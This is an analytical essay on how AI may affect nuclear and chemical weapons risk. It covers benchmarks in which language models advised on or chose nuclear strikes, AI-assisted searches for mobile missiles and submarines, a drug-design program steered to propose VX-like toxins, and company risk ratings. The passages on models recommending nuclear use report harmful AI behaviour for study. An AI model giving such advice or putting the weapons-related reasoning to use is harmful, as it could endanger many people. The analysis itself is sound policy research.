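*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) avoided some of these problems by giving the models no opponent to beat and no territory to win. Researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI wrote 76 short crisis scenarios and asked eight models to advise a real nuclear-armed state in each. The models had five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The researchers asked every question five times, with the options in random order.

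Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, making up 8% to 22% of each model's answers. The tests included GPT-5.2, which had crossed the 450 line in most of its appearances in Payne's games.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found the opposite for the same model. In scenarios labelled desperate, balanced and dominant, GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear strike in 93% to 100% of runs, whichever language the researcher used. Language affected Claude models more. In the balanced and dominant scenarios, three of them launched 52 times in English but 5 times in 180 runs in Japanese.

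| Test of GPT-5.2 | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, open-ended games | Appearances with a move at 450 or above | 17% |
| Payne, games with deadlines | Appearances with a move at 450 or above | 100% |
| Jensen and colleagues | Answers choosing nuclear use | Under 2% |
| Touchent | Runs ending in a nuclear launch | 93% to 100% |

These percentages measure different things, since a model has many chances to cross a threshold in a game but only one when answering a single question. That difference cannot explain the gap between the last two rows, however. How often a model "uses nuclear weapons" depends heavily on the scenario and the options it is given, so the rate in one test is weak evidence of what the model would do in another.

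Small changes to the prompt had smaller effects. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, the share of nuclear answers, including threats, rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and by about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7. The other five models showed no significant change. The country being advised mattered more. Averaged across the models, nuclear answers made up 31% of the advice to North Korea and 10% of the advice to the United States. Some of this difference may come from real policy, because the models' answers also reflected commitments such as China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

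The models' answers were also often inconsistent. A model's five answers to the same question all matched in only 43% of cases, and in 24% they included both nuclear and non-nuclear options.

### From simulated leaders to staff advice

These results are not a forecast of what nuclear powers will do. None of these states says that it lets a model decide on nuclear use, and seven of the nine (all but Israel and North Korea) have said in some form that humans will keep control of such decisions, according to Jensen and colleagues. Payne likewise says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos".

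He is concerned that models already advise human strategists and will do so more as they improve. Shanahan, the retired general, makes a related point about the language models that armed forces use to define problems and analyse missions. He says their output can amplify the effects of other information that leaders rely on, even if the tools have no formal connection to nuclear forces. By contrast, a Heritage Foundation commentary in August 2026 urged the Pentagon to use language models to understand escalation pathways, and RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* suggests that future systems could show leaders where escalation tends to run out of control and where they can contain it. But if giving one side a new objective is enough to turn a peaceful simulation into a nuclear war, planners would need to know the real opponent's objective before they could trust the result.

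Suppose a model, asked how to respond to an attack on a border post, would recommend a nuclear threat in one run out of five. A staff officer who asks once will probably not see that recommendation, but if five officers ask separately, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them will (1 − 0.8⁵). Each would receive a reasoned answer, with no sign that a colleague might get a different one. The staff could repeat the question and compare answers if they had a day, but with only ten minutes they might take the first one, and automation bias would make them less likely to challenge it. Carnegie scholar Tong Zhao expects governments to be cautious about bringing AI into nuclear decisions, but said in Tech Newsday's *AI war games show high rates of nuclear escalation* that shorter timelines could give them more reason to rely on automated systems.

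The experiments moderately support premise N2, the claim that AI adds errors to decisions in a crisis. The inconsistent answers are the clearest evidence, although two different answers to a hard question can both be defensible, and Jensen and colleagues did not mark any answer as correct. Forecasts are easier to judge, because the opponent's next move shows whether they were right. In Payne's games, between 51% and 66% of a model's forecasts came within 50 points of the opponent's actual move, and 6% to 11% were too low by 200 points or more, including Gemini's forecast on turn 19. But the opponents were other language models, and a model might be better or worse at predicting a human leader. The models also handled accidents badly. Accidents occurred on 46 turns, and no model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the prompts invited the models to consider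 doing so.

The experiments provide almost no evidence on the time available for decisions. Payne set deadlines in turns, and a model had as long to produce an answer on its last turn as on its first. The deadline effect suggests only that a model may give more aggressive advice if the prompt describes a crisis as the last chance to avoid defeat, which is how frightened staff might well describe it.

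The experiments also do not show that models give worse advice than people. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had human participants face the same crises, and Lamparth and colleagues used experts but left out nuclear weapons. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compares six newer models with university students who had the same briefing material and choice of actions, but students are a poor substitute for a president's advisers. Armed forces may also use models with their own instructions, documents and tools, which could behave differently from the general-purpose versions tested.

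None of these studies tested whether an officer would follow a model's recommendation. A better test of N2 would give military staff the same crisis with and without a model's advice, under a real time limit, and measure how long they took and what they recommended.

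## AI in the search for missile submarines and mobile launchers

A leader with accurate warning and sound advice could still have a reason to fire early if they feared that an enemy could find the country's hidden missiles. Premise N3 is that AI may expose second-strike forces to attack by helping an enemy find them. The public evidence for this is fairly good for fixed missile sites, weaker for missiles on trucks and very thin for submarines.

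### Why a promise of human control does not help

A country that suspects a rival can track its missile trucks might build more missiles or adopt launch on warning. It might also send the trucks out of their garrisons at the first sign of trouble, which the rival could mistake for preparations to strike. None of these choices would break a pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, because people would make them. The pledge concerns how a state decides to fire its own weapons and does not limit its search for other states' weapons.

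Geist and Lohn's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) drew on three workshops that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, held in 2017 with specialists in AI and nuclear security. They argue that a tracking system only has to seem capable to be destabilizing, and that one that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that already does. A government that knows its mobile launchers are exposed can plan to replace them, while one that is unsure may have to guess during a crisis whether they are exposed.

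The side with the tracking system could also benefit without firing, by using its rival's fear to extract concessions. Geist and Lohn worry especially about conventional weapons that could destroy nuclear ones, because a threat to use conventional weapons is easier to believe than a nuclear threat. The rival might give in or use its nuclear weapons before it lost them.

### Finding a missile on a truck

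To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker has to complete five steps:

1. **Image.** A satellite, aircraft or drone takes a picture of the right place. Ordinary cameras need daylight and a clear sky, while radar also works at night and through cloud.
2. **Detection.** An analyst or a program marks the objects that could be launchers.
3. **Identification.** The analyst or program separates real launchers from lorries, fuel tankers and decoys.
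4. **Tracking.** Later images keep up with the launcher as it drives off, including after it has passed through a tunnel or a forest.
5. **Strike.** A weapon arrives before the launcher has left the area that the blast will cover.

AI is most useful for detection and identification, and it can help with tracking by combining reports from different sensors. It cannot find a launcher that no sensor has picked up, so progress depends partly on the number of satellites, which is growing. Vantor, the American imaging company formerly called Maxar, announced plans for a fivefold increase in its fleet of 10 satellites, according to Defense One (2026). New satellites would show details as small as 20 centimetres, compared with 30 or 40 now, and two dozen others would take less detailed pictures but pass over the same places more often. The company expects to complete the fleet after 2029.

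Faster processing would also help. In a 2022 student paper, the German officer Lars Bibow proposed that satellites analyse their own images with AI and send down only the targets they identify. He argued this could cut the reconnaissance cycle from hours to minutes, fast enough to attack mobile launchers, according to a summary in Air University's *Future Space-Based ISR Capabilities*. The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence* argues that combining radar and optical satellites threatens the survival of mobile missiles, because their crews would have to hide from both kinds of sensor at once. It adds that such a system relies heavily on data networks and satellite links, which an enemy could attack. Both sources are arguing about what a system could do, not reporting measurements.

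Even if the first four steps go perfectly, the strike remains difficult because the launcher can move while the weapon is in flight. At 40 km/h, a truck can get up to 6.7 km away in ten minutes, so it could be anywhere, or on any road, within a circle of about 140 square kilometres. If the flight takes twice as long, the area is four times as large.

In a RAND model reported by Geist and Lohn, an attacker using submarine-launched missiles with a ten-minute flight time would need three 475-kiloton warheads, or five 100-kiloton warheads, to cover one mobile launcher. Covering 100 launchers with the larger warheads would take 300 of them, nearly a fifth of the 1,550 warheads that New START allowed each side before it expired. This assumes the attacker knows where every launcher is at the moment of firing.

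An attacker firing from close range would need only one or two nuclear cruise missiles, and with a flight of a few minutes even conventional weapons might work. However, an ordinary cruise missile flies only about 75 km in five minutes, so it could threaten launchers in a small country such as North Korea from offshore, but not launchers deep inside Russia or China. To strike those, an attacker would first have to move weapons close to them, and Geist and Lohn expect the owner to be extremely alarmed by that.

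### What the University of Missouri measured

*Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (Marcum, Davis and colleagues, 2017) provides the clearest public measurement of AI's value in this kind of search. The researchers looked for air-defence missile sites, which are not nuclear, along the Chinese coast near Taiwan. They trained their program on 94 sites elsewhere in China. It then searched satellite imagery of about 88,640 square kilometres, an area slightly smaller than Portugal, and produced a ranked list of about 2,100 places that might be missile sites.

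People made the final decision, accepting or rejecting each candidate on a screen. The researchers compared their results with those of three students who had searched the same region by eye. The F1 score in the table combines the share of real sites found with the share of reported sites that were real.

| Searchers | Average time | Real sites found | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three students with some experience of imagery, by eye | 57 hours | 85% | 90% |
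| Four novices, with the program | 42 minutes | 86% | 90% |
| Two experts, with the program | 43 minutes | 94% | 97% |

The novices matched the more experienced students in about an eightieth of the time. The 57 hours include a small correction because the students searched a slightly larger area. The 42 minutes exclude the time needed to prepare the images and the program's processing time, which was about 13 hours on four graphics processors. More or newer processors would shorten the processing, so the saving in human labour is the more lasting result.

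However, the program found launch sites without establishing where the trucks were. Each site was a group of launch pads up to about 250 metres across, and the images came from an existing online map. Marcum and colleagues explain that crews routinely move the missiles between sites or put them under cover, so an empty site might still be in use. A truck travelling at 40 km/h could have covered 28 km in the 42 minutes that the novices needed.

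The experiment also shows how a search can fail at a late stage. The program identified one of the region's 16 sites with more than 99.99% confidence, but the next piece of software discarded it because the program had flagged no neighbouring image. None of the six people who relied on the program saw that site. Missing one site in 16 is a good result for an intelligence agency drawing up a map, but an attacker who left that share of nuclear launchers intact could lose a city in retaliation.

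People have made similar discoveries without a program. China covered new missile silos with inflatable domes, partly to hide them from satellites. Researchers learned to look for the domes and within a month found three more fields with room for 320 silos, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York. But silos also don't move, so an attacker has years to find them.

### Listening for a submarine

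Most sensors that can find a truck cannot find a submerged submarine, because light and radar waves fade quickly in salt water. Navies rely mainly on sound, which can travel very long distances underwater. When an underwater microphone picks up a faint noise, an operator or program has to decide whether it comes from a submarine, a merchant ship, a whale or the weather. Several microphones together can give a rough position. An aircraft, ship or another submarine must then find the target, stay with it and be ready to attack. Differences in temperature and pressure bend the sound, which can leave zones where a nearby submarine is inaudible. Submarines also disturb the earth's magnetic field and the water around them, but these disturbances are hard to detect from far away.

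AI could help find submarines by recognising weak patterns in the data from many microphones, and by steering uncrewed vessels that carry more of them. It cannot recover a sound that never reached a microphone. A submarine also becomes harder to find as time passes after its pursuers lose contact. If it moves at 10 km/h, after six hours it could be anywhere in a circle of about 11,300 square kilometres.

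False alarms are another problem. Suppose ten submarines are hiding in 10 million square kilometres of ocean, which a navy divides into 100,000 equal squares. If its system detects 90% of submarines and raises a false alarm in 1% of empty squares, it would find nine submarines and raise about 1,000 false alarms. The Missouri program produced a similar ratio, with 15 real sites among 2,100 candidates, but the novices could check each candidate in little more than a second by looking at a picture. At sea, each check might take an aircraft or ship hours, and the submarine would be moving during that time.

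There seems to be no public trial of finding submarines comparable to the one in Missouri, and a navy that had a good result would keep it secret. Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* treats the use of AI and advanced sensors to locate submarines only as a possibility. According to Su and colleagues, however, a May 2024 report from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory warned that AI, quantum computing, better sensors and autonomous systems threatened American missile submarines. It recommended that the United States put some long-range missiles on trucks.

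### The chance that one submarine survives

A disarming strike has to find every submarine, or nearly every one. Suppose a country has ten at sea and an attacker finds each one independently with probability q. The chance that the attacker finds all ten is q¹⁰, so the chance that at least one stays hidden is:

1 − q¹⁰

If the attacker had a 50% chance of finding each of ten submarines, it would find five on average, but the chance that at least one stayed hidden would be 99.9%. With a 90% chance of finding each one, the chance that at least one stayed hidden would still be 65%. To be 99% sure of finding all ten, the attacker would need about a 99.9% chance of finding each one. It would also have to sink the submarines it found. If it had a 99% chance of finding each submarine and sank 95% of those it found, the chance that at least one survived would be 46%.

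These figures are reassuring only if the searches are independent, and they may not be. Ten submarines of the same design make similar noises and may use the same port and the same route to the open sea, so a new method that picks up one might pick up all of them. In the extreme case, the method works against the whole fleet with probability q and otherwise finds nothing. Each submarine is as likely to be found as before, but the chance that all ten are found rises from q^10 to q.

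| Chance of finding any one submarine (q) | At least one stays hidden, if searches are independent | At least one stays hidden, if one method finds all or none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 65% | 10% |
| 0.99 | 10% | 1% |

The two cases also call for different remedies. With independent searches at q = 0.9, doubling the fleet to 20 submarines would raise the chance that at least one stays hidden from 65% to 88%. If a single method finds them all, ten more submarines of the same kind would not help. The owner would do better to buy something the method cannot detect, which is the reasoning behind Livermore's proposal to put missiles on trucks.

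The real situation probably lies between the two columns, and neither side can know exactly where. An attacker that had followed several submarines in peacetime might be confident, but could not be sure of following the rest on the day of the attack. The owner might not know that anyone had followed them. Each government would have to estimate q, and a nervous owner might well estimate it higher than a cautious attacker would.

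Analysts also disagree about how much safety a given chance of an arsenal's survival provides. Optimists about deterrence often argue that even a vulnerable arsenal strongly deters attack, according to *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a paper from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies. On that view, a 10% chance of losing several cities would stop almost any leader from striking first. It might not stop a leader who already believed that the other side was about to attack.

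### Are hidden forces becoming easier to find?

In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) make the best-known case that technology is undermining states' ability to hide and protect their nuclear arsenals, so deterrence is "neither automatic nor permanent". Counterforce means attacking an enemy's weapons rather than its cities. An outline of a talk by Lieber at King's College London attributes the change to much more accurate weapons, which threaten hardened silos, and to a "revolution in remote sensing", which threatens concealment. AI could be part of that revolution, but the argument does not depend on it.

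Lieber and Press conclude that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid reducing its arsenal. If they are right about the technology, their advice might protect the United States while giving its rivals more reason to build weapons or launch on warning.

In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), an exchange in the same journal, Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid basis for applying their judgement to American missile submarines. Both sides could be partly right, since American submarines might remain safe while other countries' trucks, or noisier submarines, became easier to find. The weaker side would then have the greater reason to fear a first strike.

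The specialists at RAND's workshops did not agree either. One group, made up mostly of nuclear experts, concluded that AI could let a state track and target its enemy's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent AI researcher, thought the enemy could prevent this by fooling the software. Small changes to an image can make a program misclassify it, and an attacker who corrupts the training data can plant errors in advance. Others expected that even in 2040 AI would still be unable to tell real launchers from decoys.

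Deception could restore stability, since a government that trusts its decoys has less reason to launch early. But the government cannot test them against the enemy's secret software, so its trust may be misplaced. Geist and Lohn also point out that deception can help an attacker. A government that believed it could fool its enemy's warning system might think it could strike first without facing retaliation. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an essay in the Texas National Security Review, says that states may be able to use the new technologies to restore the balance, but that it is not yet clear how.

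Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said in a 2026 interview on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that an attacker trying to destroy a rival's whole arsenal would have to pinpoint every weapon, including those on submarines and mobile launchers. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* accepts that this is nearly impossible now, but suggests that AI-assisted research could change that by the mid-2030s. This forecast depends on sensors and weapons that nobody has built yet, so it can't be tested against the performance of today's sensors.

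So far, the measured results favour the sceptics. They show that AI makes image analysis much faster, but slow analysis was only one of several obstacles. An attacker must also take enough pictures, follow a moving target and hit it in time, and at sea there may be no signal to detect.

### What Russia and China fear

Geist and Lohn wrote in 2018 that Russia and China both appeared to believe that the United States was trying to use AI to threaten their nuclear forces. The United States wanted to be able to track the mobile launchers of a minor nuclear power, and Russia and China feared that the same technology would later work against them. The fear had some historical grounds, because an American research project in the late 1980s used the AI of the time to turn reconnaissance data into plans for attacking Soviet mobile missiles with B-2 bombers.

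Russian military analysts had debated their country's vulnerability in the military press for several years, and tended to assume the worst about American capabilities. Around 2000, Moscow expected to rely on mobile missiles and scrap its large silo-based ones. It later invested in a new heavy silo missile, the Sarmat, apparently because it had lost confidence that the mobile missiles would survive. Silos are easy to find, so the plan relies partly on launching during an American attack, before the warheads land. Geist and Lohn also see Status-6, a nuclear-powered underwater drone with a huge warhead, as a response to fears that American weapons and missile defences could prevent Russia from retaliating.

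This is the best evidence for N3 as a claim about behaviour, but AI was at most one cause. American missile defences and accurate conventional weapons would have worried Russian planners even without AI.

On Chinese views, Su and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University, which reported growing worry in China and Russia that technology for tracking mobile launchers would threaten their ability to retaliate once it matured. The passage closely resembles a sentence in Geist and Lohn's study, published the same year, so the Chinese paper may be repeating an American account of Chinese fears. But Su and colleagues also mention other Chinese experts who think AI could weaken deterrence and intensify arms racing.

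China may also be preparing to fire sooner. Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel in its missile force, has said that China can react "within a few minutes" and retaliate before an enemy's nuclear weapons land. Su and colleagues caution that nobody has directly linked AI to this effort.

Western governments have similar worries. In 2023 a committee of Britain's House of Lords acknowledged that AI could threaten second-strike forces and make an adversary more likely to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. Russia had returned to silos partly because it feared that an enemy could find truck-mounted missiles, but Livermore wanted such missiles in case an enemy could find submarines.

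### Limiting the search

Lin doubts that states could agree to keep AI out of the search for each other's weapons. Satellites can photograph a submarine under construction, but they can't see programmers working indoors, and a government could easily disguise what its code is for. He concludes that nobody could verify such an agreement, even with intrusive inspections. This supports premise N4, which holds that treaties based on counting and inspecting objects do not cover software.

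But the search depends on hardware as well as software. Participants in the RAND workshops noted that states could monitor and control the aircraft, satellites and other platforms that carry the sensors. Geist and Lohn suggest verifiable agreements not to base or deploy weapons suited to a disarming strike within a certain distance of mobile launchers. This might work because, in their model, a launcher is hard to destroy from far away even when the enemy knows its position. The owner would then have less reason to launch early, however good the enemy's software became.

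A similar rule at sea might keep submarine-hunting vessels out of agreed patrol areas. Compliance would be harder to check because underwater drones are difficult to find. The other side would also learn from the agreement where to look for submarines.

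## The drug-design model that proposed nerve agents

In 2021 a small American drug company changed its software to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours the program listed 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and many other known chemical weapons. People who think AI endangers the chemical weapons ban often cite this experiment. It supports premise C1, that AI eases the design of toxic chemicals. But the company made none of the molecules, and the Chemical Weapons Convention would ban any of them as a weapon.

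### What the company did

The Swiss government's Spiez Laboratory holds a conference every two years on how new science could affect the chemical and biological weapons treaties. For the 2021 meeting, the organisers invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to talk about how someone might misuse drug-discovery AI. The company's researchers later admitted that the idea had never occurred to them before.

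Their molecule generator normally rewards molecules expected to act on a chosen target in the body and penalises those that a second program predicts will be toxic. For the talk, the researchers made it reward predicted toxicity and steered it towards molecules resembling VX. They published the results in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2022 and withheld details of the method.

The 40,000 are molecules whose predicted scores passed a threshold the researchers set. Modern Diplomacy's *Rethinking Chemical Weapons Governance in the Age of AI* calls them "40,000 toxic molecules", but the researchers tested none of them. If only 1% were as poisonous as predicted, the list would still contain 400 dangerous poisons, but nobody could tell which 400 without making and testing the molecules.

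The program predicted that many of the new molecules would be more toxic than VX, but such predictions usually become less reliable the less a molecule resembles those in the data. The toxicity data came mainly from pesticides, pollutants and medicines, and the researchers found that the new molecules were quite unlike these. The known nerve agents on the list are better evidence of the program's ability. None of them was in the training data, so the program had apparently learned something about what makes a molecule poisonous, although the researchers had steered its search towards one of them.

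The six hours were running time on the company's own server. Specialists with decades of experience had already built the generator and the toxicity models. They noted that similar software was freely available and argued that machine learning "dramatically" lowers the technical barriers for anyone who can code and understand the output, though they did not test this with anyone outside their own group.

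### From a design to a weapon

Turning a new molecule into a weapon takes six steps, and the experiment covered only two of them.

| Step | What it involves | Part of the experiment? |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Proposing a molecule | Yes |
| Prediction of toxicity | Estimating whether it would harm people | Yes, in software only |
| Synthesis | Making it without being poisoned | No |
| Precursors | Obtaining the ingredients | No |
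| Stability | Keeping it potent in storage | No |
| Delivery | Exposing victims to it | No |

The researchers did not check whether chemists could make the molecules, or use software to work out how. They thought those steps might not be far off, because such software was available, companies make molecules to order and automated laboratories were improving. They concluded that an autonomous system for creating a chemical weapon was "entirely feasible". This conclusion went far beyond what they had shown, and they acknowledged elsewhere in the article that making harmful substances still takes some expertise in chemistry or toxicology.

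A calculation with invented figures shows why help with design may matter less than it seems. If a group has an even chance of succeeding at each of the six steps, its chance of completing all six is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. If software guarantees success at the first two, the chance rises to 0.5⁴, or about 6%. But the group could gain as much by choosing an agent already known to be toxic, such as sarin. Help with synthesis would help more. If it raised the chance of success at that step from 50% to 80%, a group using a known agent would have a 10% chance overall.

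The Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo used a known agent, sarin, in its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway. Modern Diplomacy reports that the attack killed 13 people and injured 5,800. It also describes the group's delivery method as crude, and a molecule generator would not have improved that method.

A new molecule would appeal mainly to someone trying to avoid controls. The researchers warned that planning software might find ways to make chemical weapons without the ingredients that governments watch. Heydenrych, in *New Perspectives on the Fight against Chemical Weapons*, reports a similar warning from an OPCW conference in Rabat in October 2024. The conference's main message about chemistry was that openly available retrosynthesis programs could let people with limited training make chemicals that only professionals could make before. She adds that people still need some expertise to check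 what the programs produce, and describes no trial in which untrained people succeeded.

Specialists disagree about how much protection the practical steps offer. According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, AI can give sophisticated laboratory guidance but cannot yet replace the materials and physical experiments needed to make and spread a pathogen. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments put too much faith in tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people supposedly cannot learn from instructions. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. Both arguments concern biological weapons, and an explosive is an imperfect comparison for a nerve agent because a small leak of the agent can kill the person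 making it.

The group that would benefit most from help with design is therefore likely to get stuck at a later stage. A state with weapons chemists could do more with a list of candidates, but Soviet chemists developed the Novichok agents without one.

### Unlisted does not mean legal

Premise C2 is that the new chemicals fall outside the convention's schedules. The researchers did not report how many of their 40,000 molecules did. A molecule can be new to science and still be covered by the schedules, because several entries cover whole families. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, gives an estimate of 300 billion theoretically possible structures for the Novichok families that Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed for listing. The schedules also list VX as part of a family, so a program steered towards VX may well propose many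 molecules that are already covered.

The lists do have gaps. In August 2020, less than three months after the Novichok entries took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another Novichok agent. The OPCW reported that this agent shared features with two of the new entries but was not on the schedules. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete. His argument does not depend on AI, and AI could only add to a problem chemists had already created.

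The convention's general purpose criterion covers unlisted chemicals, including molecules that nobody has yet imagined. Some commentators nevertheless treat unlisted chemicals as though they were permitted. Modern Diplomacy warns of new toxic chemicals "beyond the scope of the CWC", and Heydenrych of "compound classes not covered by the Convention", although she explains earlier in the same article that the convention forbids using unlisted chlorine to harm people. Members also promise not to develop chemical weapons, so a state that used a molecule generator to plan one would arguably break the convention before any chemist made anything, though this would be hard to detect.

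### What it took to list the Novichok agents

Soviet work on these agents began in the 1970s, according to former weapons scientists. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but did not try to include them in the convention. The governments feared exposing their intelligence sources and drawing attention to a new class of nerve agent.

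The Salisbury attack of March 2018 made that caution pointless. That October, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two Novichok families to Schedule 1. Russia, which denied Britain's accusation that it was responsible for the attack, put forward its own list in November and later formally objected to the joint proposal. It eventually dropped one disputed group of chemicals, and the members approved both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019. This was the first change to the schedules since the convention took effect. Nearly 21 months passed between the attack and the vote, though Modern Diplomacy says it took almost 17 months to list the Novichoks. The change took effect in June 2020.

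AI-generated designs would be even harder to list. Members argued for months over whether a few groups of chemicals met the criteria for Schedule 1, and they could hardly vote on 40,000 untested predictions. Publishing the list would also give candidates to anyone looking for a poison.

After the vote, the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) explained what the change required of members. The table shows the requirements that listing a chemical adds.

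| | Unlisted nerve agent | Nerve agent in Schedule 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the convention ban it as a weapon? | Yes | Yes |
| Must members declare facilities that make it for protective research? | Generally no | Yes, with an exemption for small research and medical laboratories |
| Do inspectors check those facilities? | Generally no | Yes |
| Can the OPCW investigate its use? | Yes | Yes |

A government with a secret weapons program would not declare it, whether or not the schedules listed the chemical. Members also do not have to declare facilities they have dismantled. Russia announced in April 2018, a month after Britain accused it of the Salisbury attack, that it would demolish the Shikhany research centre, where former Soviet scientists say the Novichoks originated. Costanzi and Koblentz pointed out that Russia would not have to declare the site if it finished the demolition before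 the new entries took effect. Listing a chemical still makes cheating riskier, because inspectors who found an undeclared stock of a Schedule 1 agent could report a breach without having to determine its intended use.

Kelle raises the more everyday problem that many of the officials who implement the convention are not chemists and may struggle to compare a molecule's structure with the description of a listed family. Researchers have proposed software that would make the comparison, though somebody still has to turn it into a tool that non-chemists can use routinely. This would help officials recognise a listed chemical, but they would still have to judge whether an unlisted one was meant as a weapon.

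Laboratories can identify an unlisted agent after an attack, as they did in the Salisbury and Navalny cases, but a declaration or an inspection might have revealed it much earlier. C2 is therefore partly right about detection, but it gives no reason to think that the prohibition itself has narrowed.

### How AI companies rate their models

Concern has since spread from specialised molecule generators to general-purpose language models, which could in principle advise someone on several of the six steps. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, rates chemical and biological weapons together. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July, it defined two thresholds:

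- **CB-1:** the model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known chemical or biological weapons and deploy them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage.
- **CB-2:** the model can replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon, including testing, formulating and spreading it.

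Anthropic treated Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The CB-1 rating was a precaution, because the company found it hard to be fully sure whether a model had crossed that threshold. It responded with safeguards, including software to block dangerous exchanges as they happen. A month earlier, Anthropic had judged that the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 would give limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, though the company was uncertain.

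The drug company's experiment would fall far short of CB-2, which covers everything from design to dissemination. But Anthropic has also changed the threshold. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous people, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. Anthropic acknowledged that its models might provide significant help to such people while falling short of the new threshold, so a model could already have met the old one.

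*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a stronger model, agreed that the model was probably below CB-2, but the reviewers were much less satisfied with the evidence. Anthropic had relied heavily on the judgement of a few experts, only three of whom had assessed how much the model could help with chemical weapons. The company had shown outside organisations a near-final version to assess other risks, but disclosed no independent check of this one.

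These ratings measure what a model can do, not whether it will help. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported that in tests Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 gave small amounts of support to efforts to develop chemical weapons. This result doesn't show how useful the help would have been, because a willing model may know too little to do harm.

OpenAI also puts biological and chemical risk in a single category. It rated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, as "High" in that category without definitive evidence that it was dangerous. NTI's *Risky Business* praised the company for its caution. A joint rating can justify stronger safeguards, but the public cannot tell from it how much the model could help with a chemical weapon in particular.

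### Is chemical risk measured too little?

The blogger osint4cbrne argues in *Mind the Chemical Gap* that AI developers test their models in detail on biology and assume the results hold for chemistry. Chemical and biological weapons need different ingredients and supply chains, so a model's biology scores might not reveal that it has become more dangerous in chemistry.

Anthropic's documents lend this some support. Its card for Claude Opus 5 has about one page on chemical evaluations and about nine on biological ones, and describes the automated tests for both thresholds as biological. The card for Opus 4.5, from November 2025, has less than a page on chemical risk and about ten pages of biological results, and the Opus 4.6 card, from three months later, has a similar balance. Both of these earlier cards list Anthropic's work with CAISI, a US government institute that tests AI, under biology.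 The UK AI Security Institute also tested Opus 5 for Anthropic, but on cyberattacks and the model's own behaviour.

Page counts are a crude measure, and a company might keep its chemical results short to prevent misuse. But there are similar signs elsewhere. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) includes a developer that evaluates chemical weapons risk, yet two of the three multiple-choice tests listed are about biology. In April 2026, TakeOverBench's *Chemical weapons development*, a page on a public tracker that had not been updated for 13 months, still showed a score of 66% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The score came from ChemBench, a set of more than 2,700 general chemistry questions that test knowledge a student or a drug company would also want.

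A reasonable argument for putting biology first is that a pathogen can spread from person to person, so one release could kill far more people than a nerve agent would. That is a reason to spend more on biological tests, but not to replace chemical tests with them. A more general criticism, made in a TIME essay, is that safety work concentrates on a lone terrorist with a virus and pays much less attention to other dangers.

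Both of Anthropic's thresholds concern weapons that could cause catastrophic harm, while the convention bans chemical weapons of any size. A model might therefore help a group make a banned weapon and carry out an attack like the one in Tokyo without reaching the scale of harm that Anthropic has in mind.

osint4cbrne adds that chemical tests ask what a model knows, how it reasons or what it refuses to answer. None asks whether it could help an analyst find a secret weapons program in customs records, satellite images and purchase orders. Such a test would bear directly on the weakness that C2 identifies, because an unlisted chemical leaves no declaration for inspectors to check.

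### Civilian software, not military AI

In *The Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on Chemical Security*, a talk for the US government's cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, Ekins (2024) described Collaborations Pharmaceuticals as a private company that develops software for drug discovery and consumer products. The US National Institutes of Health had helped pay for its software. The danger could arise without any armed force adopting the technology, so "militarisation" is a misleading name for it.

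Norms for military AI do not cover such a company, and a promise to keep a human in control does not help if that human wants the poison. The company's researchers also had a "human-in-the-loop", but they relied on that person's conscience to stop the experiment from going further.

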